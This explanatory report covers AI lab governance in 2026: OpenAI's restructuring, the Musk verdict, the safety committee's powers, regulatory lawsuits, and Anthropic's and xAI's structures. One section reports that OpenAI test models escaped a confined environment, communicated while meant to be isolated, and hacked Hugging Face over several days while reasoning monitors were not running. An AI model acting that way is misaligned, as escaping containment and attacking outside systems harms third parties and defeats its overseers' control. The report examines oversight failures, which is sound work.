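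Musk sued in federal court in California in August 2024. He said that Altman and Brockman had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and turned it into an $800 billion business that had abandoned its mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. Musk's legal claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, meaning roughly that the two men had misused money given for a charitable purpose and kept gains that weren't theirs. He also accused Microsoft of helping them through its $10 billion investment in 2023.

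Musk had three years to bring the trust claim, so he had to show that the breach happened, or that he discovered it, after August 2021. OpenAI argued that he had sued far too late, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company began in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said had removed the caps on profits. OpenAI did not formally abolish the caps until October 2025. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to throw the case out on these grounds and left the dates for the jury to decide.

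On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that both claims came too late. They reached the same conclusion about Microsoft. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge said she would accept it. She had already begun to hear evidence about remedies, and Musk's first witness had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. That is about 3,500 times what he gave, whereas the first investors in the capped-profit company had accepted a maximum return of 100 times their investment.

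The jurors stopped at the first question on their form, which concerned timing, and never considered whether anyone had breached a trust. Molo made this point and said he planned to appeal. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, nonetheless called the decision substantive and said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts".

The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict does not affect their powers over the charity. Some of the most useful facts about how the nonprofit supervises the business came from sworn testimony at the trial rather than from anything the restructuring agreements required OpenAI to publish.

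### What the safety committee did

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified on 12 May that the committee had made two formal requests to delay a model. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, Kolter also reported no pushback from the company.

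This is the best available evidence that the nonprofit can restrain the business. In 2023 its directors dismissed the chief executive and had to reinstate him within five days. Delaying one model is far less disruptive and gives staff and investors much less reason to revolt, so the committee can do it without putting the whole company at risk.

But OpenAI has not disclosed when the delays happened or why. The committee has had this authority since September 2024, so one or both may have come before the new structure existed. The delays could have lasted days or months, and managers might have waited anyway. The lack of pushback may mean managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything expensive.

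### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a confined environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement.

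OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to intervene. In May a team noticed agents communicating when they should have been isolated, but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests, but advised that stopping them "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning did not run on these tests.

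It is not publicly known whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which was little use here because the models did the damage during testing. Its remit also covers safety practices during development, so it could have demanded better-controlled tests, but only if someone had told it about the warning signs. Kolter sees only what OpenAI Group's directors see, so he would not have heard about an incident that staff thought too minor to mention to them.

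The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions has a similar gap, because it binds directors, while employees made the known decisions to continue testing. Not For Private Gain judges OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, largely because of the breach, but no public evidence shows a director weighing safety against profit. The directors may have obeyed the rule perfectly without it affecting what happened.

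OpenAI called the incident a possible "warning shot". In August it paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, which it thought might have a critical level of hacking ability. It also promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The existing version, from April 2025, predated the restructuring and did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The pause shows it would accept some delay after a serious accident, but nothing published shows whether the SSC requested the pause or approved the restart.

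### Who does the supervising

The SSC consists of part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of them worked on oversight. The Foundation still had no chief executive. OpenAI Group lends the Foundation staff under a confidential contract, so the committee may have help that outsiders do not know about.

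When asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation does the AI research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". A committee that can overrule the company's safety assessment needs at least a few people who can tell when that assessment is wrong, though it would be wasteful for the Foundation to duplicate the company's laboratory.

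Some of this expertise may come from outside. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would independently evaluate its models' safeguards, monitoring and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The assessors could give the SSC evidence that does not depend on the company's managers, if the committee sees it. But the restructuring agreements do not require the programme, so it is less protected than the committee's own powers.

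### Directors on two boards

Nubank chief executive David Vélez and BNY chief executive Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Two of the Foundation's eleven directors have sat only on its board since Paul Christiano's appointment in September, about six weeks before the agreed deadline. If a simple majority decides, dismissing OpenAI Group's directors takes six votes, so at least four people who serve on both boards would have to vote to remove their colleagues or themselves.

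*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Its author appears to be EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups that wants an independent charity to control OpenAI's nonprofit assets. The review describes a May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as its authors' own, and the coalition sent him a letter that month. The review is therefore an opponent's assessment, but much of its evidence on conflicts of interest comes from documents disclosed in Musk's lawsuit.

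Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They are still a majority after Christiano's appointment:

| Director | Outside interest |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
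| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a major customer; also owns equity in the chipmaker Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Leads Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Leads BNY, a customer |

These interests do not all favour the same decisions. A bank that buys OpenAI's software wants it to be good and cheap, and could be among the first to suffer if it is unsafe. Someone who owns part of a chipmaker or an energy company gains when OpenAI buys more computing power, so they have a personal reason to want faster growth.

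In the clearest example, OpenAI made a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after signing the agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held equity in Cerebras. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate. Outsiders can't tell whether the three men stayed out of the decision, because OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. The contract may still have been a good one, since OpenAI needs a great many chips.

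OpenAI does well by a narrow test of independence, since Altman is the only director who works for the company. The events of July give some support both to critics of the overlapping boards and to OpenAI, which defends them. One argument for overlap is that directors who run the business should be the first to hear about a problem in its laboratory. If they didn't hear about the July events, the Foundation gained nothing from sharing directors with the company.

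The report card also criticises OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission statement, but this complaint is weaker. Fortune (2026) found that the tax form released in November 2025 no longer included the word "safely", which had appeared in every earlier filing. But the new wording, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, is essentially the mission in the 2018 Charter, and OpenAI Group's charter now contains a safety rule that the old tax forms did not. The report card's list of four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years is more relevant, because people on those teams might have caught the problem. The last of the four, the Preparedness team, closed shortly before the breach.

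### Official inquiries

The breach drew in many regulators who had played no part in the restructuring. On 3 August fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Separately, the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation into Altman's investments, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, to examine his business dealings before OpenAI lists on the stock market.

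California went furthest, suing both the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Bonta had said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". He now alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

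Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint, which describes what OpenAI handed over as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If Bonta's account is right, neither his subpoenas nor the quarterly meetings he secured in the restructuring agreements gave him the information he needed.

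OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targeted something "every major AI lab" faced, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It had earlier urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. The claim about other labs is partly true, because models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. The reply is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to have the most mission-focused governance in the industry, which should have made it better able than other labs to prevent such an accident.

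Although Attorney General Bonta had negotiated special commitments from OpenAI, his suit over safety failures relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. These apply to ordinary businesses too, so he could have brought much the same case against a developer with no affiliated charity. Four days earlier, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI had filed a similar suit. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants alongside OpenAI.

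### The missing mission report

OpenAI Group's first annual report on its progress towards the mission was due by 28 October 2026, if the first year ran from the closing of the restructuring. The report had not appeared by early September, when Not For Private Gain published its review, and it seems not to have appeared by early December.

Without the report, outsiders have to guess whether OpenAI is meeting many of its other commitments. Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and "presumed compliant" with eight, usually because it had seen no sign of a breach. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three, on safety decisions, resources for the nonprofit and the independence of directors. It found that OpenAI had partly met one, on protecting teenagers and others, and that the evidence on another, about board committees,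 was unclear. The remaining two were the report and the second Foundation-only director, whom OpenAI appointed soon after the assessment.

These are campaigners' judgements too. Tyler Whitmer, who signed the September review, is one of the lawyers in the four nonprofits' lawsuit. But OpenAI could easily settle several of the disputed points by publishing a report that states how many people work for the SSC, when the committee delayed a model, and what it learned about the tests before July. OpenAI could also explain whether it still intends to honour the Charter's promise to assist a rival that is close to building AGI.

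### The Foundation's money

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to further shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Its tax filing, as reported by The New York Times and quoted on Slashdot, also lists about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations during the year, or 0.025% of those assets. The 5% payout rule for private foundations, which does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, would have required more than $8 billion.

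The percentage makes the first year look worse than it was. The Foundation did not receive its shares until late October, and it could not spend them until it found a way to sell or borrow against them. It gave away roughly three times the $14 million it had at the start of the year.

Grants have since grown. The Foundation has approved $1 billion in commitments over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. A spokesperson said the shares would support the mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. The new commitments are about 0.6% of the Foundation's $167 billion in assets. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion it promised in October 2025.

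A new charity has good reasons to start slowly, since it needs staff who can tell good projects from bad ones. The Foundation has hired experienced people, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, to run its work on reducing risks from AI. But Taylor had defended the exchange of capped profits for shares partly because it gave the nonprofit large resources before AGI arrived. Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is even roughly right, most of the money will arrive after AGI does.

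Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the Foundation could end up covering the company's expenses. The Foundation helped to found RAISE US, a programme to help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to support the programme from their corporate funds, so OpenAI Group might have paid if the Foundation had not. A much larger sum could be at stake in OpenAI's proposal for each AI company to give the US government 5% of its equity. OpenAI has not explained whose shares it would use. If they came from the Foundation, it would lose about a fifth of its stake and the other shareholders would lose nothing.

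### What a stock market listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing (AP, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI wants to raise money because it spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which puts the target valuation at $1 trillion.

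A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the public would buy ordinary shares and the Foundation would keep its Class N stock. OpenAI Group would also need the Foundation's written approval for any charter change that harmed the holder of that stock. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights and the Foundation's power over the board will survive the listing.

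But the Foundation would find it harder to block a shareholder vote to remove its directors. When it held 26%, its opponents needed about 90% of the remaining shares. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3%, and its opponents needed only about 86% of the rest. Selling new shares in a listing would reduce both percentages further.

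The Foundation could also sell its own shares in the listing. This would raise cash for grants and reduce its financial conflict of interest, since it would gain less from a profitable but risky release, and it would keep the Class N stock. But selling would also weaken its defence against investors. If it sold all its ordinary shares, it would have no votes against a removal, and its opponents would need only two-thirds of the shares instead of 86%.

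A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue over the directors' balancing duty. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the stake they need to sue would fall from $20 billion to $2 million. A small fund could then sue to protect the mission or to seek more profit.

Daily trading in the company's shares might matter more than any of these rules. If the SSC halted an important model, the share price would probably fall within hours, and employees would see their own savings shrink. In 2023 a pending share sale gave staff a strong reason to oppose the board. A listing would let employees sell whenever they liked, which could make some of them less dependent on a single decision, but those who kept their shares would still have a lot to lose.

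Bracy, a member of EyesOnOpenAI, argues that investors may not understand what they are buying. She and her co-author, Orson Aguilar, say that no charity of this kind has ever taken public a company it controls, and that a court might later order OpenAI to give the Foundation more shares if it finds the 2025 exchange unfair. They want the SEC to delay the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI has fully disclosed these risks. They also claim that no independent appraiser confirmed the exchange, though OpenAI says that independent advisers assisted the nonprofit's board and Delaware hired its own financial adviser.

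The request for disclosure is sensible even if no court reopens the exchange. A warning as plain as the one OpenAI gave investors in 2019 would make it harder for public shareholders to complain if the SSC later stops a profitable product.

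## Benefit corporations without a nonprofit parent, 2021 to 2026

Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 as a Delaware public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, also without a nonprofit parent, but it gave up its benefit status after about a year. A company like this has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, so its mission depends on its charter and on whoever holds the votes. Anthropic has built an elaborate system for distributing those votes.

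### Why Anthropic's founders chose a company

Anthropic explained its strategy in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It expected AI to have a very large effect, perhaps within a decade, and thought nobody yet knew how to make powerful systems reliably safe. It argued that much of the research that might help needs very large models, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in them and some safety methods, such as having one model criticise another's answers, work only when the models are already capable. Large models are expensive, so a laboratory that accepts this argument needs investors and eventually revenue.

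The founders also wanted to influence the rest of the industry. A developer with a leading model can show competitors and governments that a precaution is commercially practical, and its customers may start to expect the same from others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic still judges itself partly on what other companies do. One of the five goals in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that AI safety should become "a universal practice backstopped by law".

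A company could raise money much faster than a charity. Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, brought in $124 million, more than donors gave OpenAI in its first three years. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Starting as a company also spared Anthropic a conversion like OpenAI's, with its disputes over what a charity's rights were worth. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says in an interview (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*) that OpenAI's early choice of a nonprofit limited everything it did later, whereas Anthropic's founders "could have chosen whatever structure they wanted".

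Any developer can use the argument for working at the frontier, which weakens it. Altman made a version of it about Google in 2015, OpenAI put it in its Charter in 2018, and OpenAI's lawyers repeated it to California's attorney general in 2025. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted a safer alternative to OpenAI, so Google now has two more strong competitors. Anthropic warned about this race, but the race is now part of its case for buying its shares. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its core plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and that rivals will beat it if it fails.

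Anthropic's defenders can argue that Google and OpenAI were going to build these models anyway, and that if the most cautious people stay out, the least cautious will set the pace. This is a good argument, but it justifies Anthropic's existence only if Anthropic behaves better than its rivals and its good influence outweighs the extra speed its competition causes. Both conditions are hard to check because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. A developer that has to be at the frontier to do any good can also use this argument to justify matching any rival's pace, unless it commits beforehand to conditions under which it would stop.

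### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

With PBC status alone, Anthropic's investors could have elected a board that cared mainly about profit. In 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects some of the directors through a special class of stock, Class T. Anthropic (2026) describes it as an independent body that "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". The trustees own no shares in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as the OpenAI nonprofit's directors did.

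The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October 2026. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment and expected the stock market listing to put growing pressure on the arrangement.

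Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, who left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees choose directors and do not assess models, so they may not need deep technical knowledge, but they do need to recognise when those directors are accepting weak evidence that a model is safe. An economist or a health executive might find that difficult.

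The trust could at first elect only a minority of the board, but was due to elect a majority by 2027. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted four trust seats on a board of seven. Holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock had elected the investor Yasmin Razavi.

One of the four trust seats was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. In a tie, the chief executive had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least five months, the trust controlled most of the seats but could not count on winning a vote, though the trustees could have changed this by filling the empty seat.

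From the beginning, a large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, but did not publish the percentages required. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The essay also noted that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. A trust with no individual beneficiaries needs someone who can enforce it, but this rule gave that power to the people the trust was supposed to restrain.

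Fried and Reiter admire this provision, which they call a "kill switch", and think it makes Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. Fried told Gioino that if investors strongly dislike what the guardians are planning, he expects the guardians to "back off". The critic and the admirer make roughly the same prediction, that the trustees would give way in a serious conflict with investors, but they disagree about whether that is a fault. Fried also acknowledged that nobody has tested the provision.

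For three years outsiders debated the trust without seeing its governing document. loops found that the company's charter did not let other shareholders override the trust, because converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent, and inferred that the override must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic later released the trust and founder agreements with its share prospectus.

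### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, calls its structure "novel". It kept the trust but added a second controlling body, a company owned by the seven co-founders and known as the Founder LLC. Anthropic's stock now comes in five classes:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Yes |
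| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust, with a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | The Founder LLC, with a single share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The founders' 50.1% applies to general shareholder resolutions, in which the trust has no say. It does not let the Founder LLC outvote the trust when the trust elects its majority of the directors. Together they choose the entire board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

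Anthropic says it gives the founders so much power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, 2026). The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote but own only about a tenth of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, out of a total of roughly 17 billion implied by Lichtenberg's estimate that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same share of the vote.

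The pledge also affects the founders' incentives. At $97 a share, each founder's holding is worth about $23 billion. If a safety delay cut the share price by 10%, each would lose $2.3 billion before donating the pledged shares and about $470 million after. That is still a large loss, but a founder who expects to donate most of the shares has less to gain personally from hurrying. But the founders may still want a high share price so that their chosen charities receive as much as possible.

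The founders' side may still control the votes of some donated shares. Rijo found that two charities holding shares in Anthropic have given Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, irrevocable authority to vote on their behalf. At OpenAI, by contrast, a charity owns shares in the business and appoints its directors.

Anthropic filed an amended prospectus in early November, adding third-quarter results and new text about AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On 10 November it offered 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed the first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close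 17% above IPO price*).

Anthropic's listing is useful evidence about OpenAI's claim in December 2024 that investors needed a more conventional structure. Anthropic's structure is about as unusual as any in the industry, yet investors paid more than the price the company first proposed for shares that cannot decide an election. This suggests that investors will readily give up votes if the company is growing fast enough. But their returns are not capped, so the listing doesn't show whether they would have accepted a cap on profits.

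### Who would win an argument about a delay?

Suppose Anthropic has finished a very profitable model. The trustees think it needs three more months of testing, while the founders and the public shareholders want to release it now.

The trustees cannot order the delay, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise the company and speak to the directors they elected. If all four trust seats are filled and those directors agree with the trustees, the four can outvote the other three directors and make the company wait. If the four side with the founders, the trustees can replace them. The new directors would have to balance profit against the mission, as in any PBC, but could lawfully decide that the tests were worth the lost revenue.

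So the trustees win at first, if they are united, have filled their seats and are willing to dismiss people. The founders cannot use the Class F share to stop them, because it doesn't count in the election of the trust's directors. The public shareholders cannot stop them either.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. In June, Gioino's headline described Anthropic's mission as one that "Wall Street can veto", because a large majority of investors could end the trust. By November the Founder LLC held more than half of the general votes, and outside investors could no longer expect to win a vote against it. If Mowshowitz is right, the people best placed to override the trustees are now the managers and staff whom the trustees are meant to supervise.

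Employees' votes could protect the mission if the staff believe in it. Many people joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety, and a founder who wanted to abolish the trust for profit would have to persuade them. But employees also own shares, and 97% of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023 when a share sale was at stake. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's have a formal vote, which they would lose if they joined a competitor.

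The result is different if the founders want the delay and everyone else wants to release the model. The founders run the company, so they can wait, and public shareholders cannot vote them out. The trust's directors could overrule them, but trustees who exist to protect the mission would have little reason to insist on a faster release. Anthropic's structure therefore protects cautious founders much better than it protects cautious trustees.

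The founders could also disagree. If a majority cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes divide in the same way as the Class A votes. The founders might split over whether to put safety or profit first, and in a shareholder vote the ordinary investors would then decide. The deadlock rule does stop any one founder from taking control, which was the fear that ended OpenAI's talks with Musk in 2017.

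The founders' control is not permanent, because the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which slows down anyone trying to take over the company by replacing its directors. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock passing to someone who does not share the mission, in which case directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

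### Pressure from suppliers

None of these votes controls the companies that sell Anthropic its computing power. By November 2026 Anthropic had $895.4 billion of computing commitments, according to Rijo. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. Anthropic expects to grow, and the payments fall due over a long period. But a company with commitments this large cannot easily withhold its main product for a year, even if its trustees want it to.

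Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors or lenders. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic kept the targets confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much a delayed product would affect that funding. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for renting chips to Anthropic. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic breaches certain terms.

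This resembles the revenue target that OpenAI pursued in 2022 to satisfy Microsoft, which had no seat on its board. Google and Amazon mostly hold non-voting Class N stock, but a funder who can attach conditions to the next payment doesn't need a vote to influence the company. Anthropic has more room to refuse such conditions because it is less dependent on any single supplier than OpenAI was and had a great deal of cash even before the listing.

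### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

| | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects a majority, and the founders normally decide the rest |
| Must any decision ignore profit? | Yes, decisions about safety and security | No, directors balance profit against other interests |
| Can a public official enforce the mission? | Yes, the attorneys general of California and Delaware have specific powers | No official has a specific role |

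The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over directors than Anthropic's trust does, but Anthropic has kept the people who supervise separate from those they supervise, which OpenAI has mostly failed to do. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, whereas none of Anthropic's four trustees is a director of the company or owns its shares.

The separation is less complete inside Anthropic's board. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power, which exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Two outsiders, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

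OpenAI has a stronger rule about profit than Anthropic. Anthropic's directors may disregard profit in a safety decision, but their PBC duty doesn't require them to. The trust's task is to help Anthropic balance its goals "responsibly". That wording would be of little use to a trustee trying to prove that the board had got the balance wrong.

Anthropic's mission is also harder for the public to enforce. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in November 2026 under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and could bring a similar case against Anthropic. But Anthropic has no charity whose directors an attorney general could question, and it signed no restructuring agreement. The listing does make it easier for shareholders to sue over the balancing duty, because it lowers the minimum stake they need. If Anthropic had stayed private, that minimum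 would have been $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported before the sale. It is now $2 million, or about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price.

Anthropic does better than OpenAI on public reporting. It published its public benefit report, with a closing commentary by the trust, and promises to publish one every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. OpenAI Group's first mission report, which the restructuring agreements require, still seems to be missing. But Anthropic's report assesses the company against goals it chose itself, and Anthropic could stop publishing it without breaking any agreement with a regulator.

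The two companies also differ in what they set aside for the public. Anthropic has put the 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $82 billion at $97 each, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that attorneys general supervise, had a larger stake, at 26% of the company when the restructuring closed.

### xAI gives up its benefit status

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation whose stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had ended this status by 9 May 2024 without announcing it publicly. Three months after the change, Musk sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that it had abandoned its mission.

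Hardly anyone noticed that xAI had dropped its PBC status in May 2024. In April 2025, when OpenAI defended its own plan to become a PBC, it said that xAI was one too. OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Musk and had good reason to look for inconsistencies, but it apparently did not know about the change. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion in its stock market listing in June.

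Losing benefit corporation status may not have changed xAI's behavior much, since a benefit corporation's directors can already give profit the most weight. But xAI had no trust or foundation whose consent it needed, and the episode shows how little the status protects a mission when one person controls the company and nobody else has to consent.

Dropping PBC status would be harder for Anthropic. Delaware requires approval from both the board and a majority of the votes. The trust elects most of Anthropic's board and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so the trust's directors and the founders would normally both have to agree. Public shareholders could not force or prevent the change. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's approval to change its mission and would have to notify California's attorney general in advance.

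## Laboratories that try to avoid commercial pressure altogether, 2014 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all took investors' money. A few other laboratories have tried to do without investors, or at least without customers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), EleutherAI and LawZero are nonprofits. Safe Superintelligence has investors but planned to sell nothing until it had built an AI far more capable than people. The three nonprofits have produced useful research on budgets far smaller than a leading company's, but none has built a model that competes with the best, and they depend on donors with their own aims.

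### The Allen Institute for AI

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in Seattle in 2014. It is a 501(c)(3) charity with about 200 staff. In an interview published by Ai2 (2026), its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, says that being a nonprofit lets the institute work on problems that need sustained attention and may not bring benefits soon. Ai2 also releases more of its work than most developers do, publishing the training data, the code and versions saved during training for its Olmo language models, as well as the finished weights.

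Its flagship model, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), building it took about 56 days on 1,024 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, an average of about $2.75 million every 43 minutes.

The $2.75 million leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that was true of Olmo 3, and the $2.75 million paid for the other 18%, the total computing cost was about $15 million.

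A charity could afford one large training run. *Olmo 3* cites a cost of $5.576 million for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to the best American models when it appeared in late 2024. It is much harder to pay for all the experiments that come before such a run, and then to repeat the whole process every few months with more computing power.

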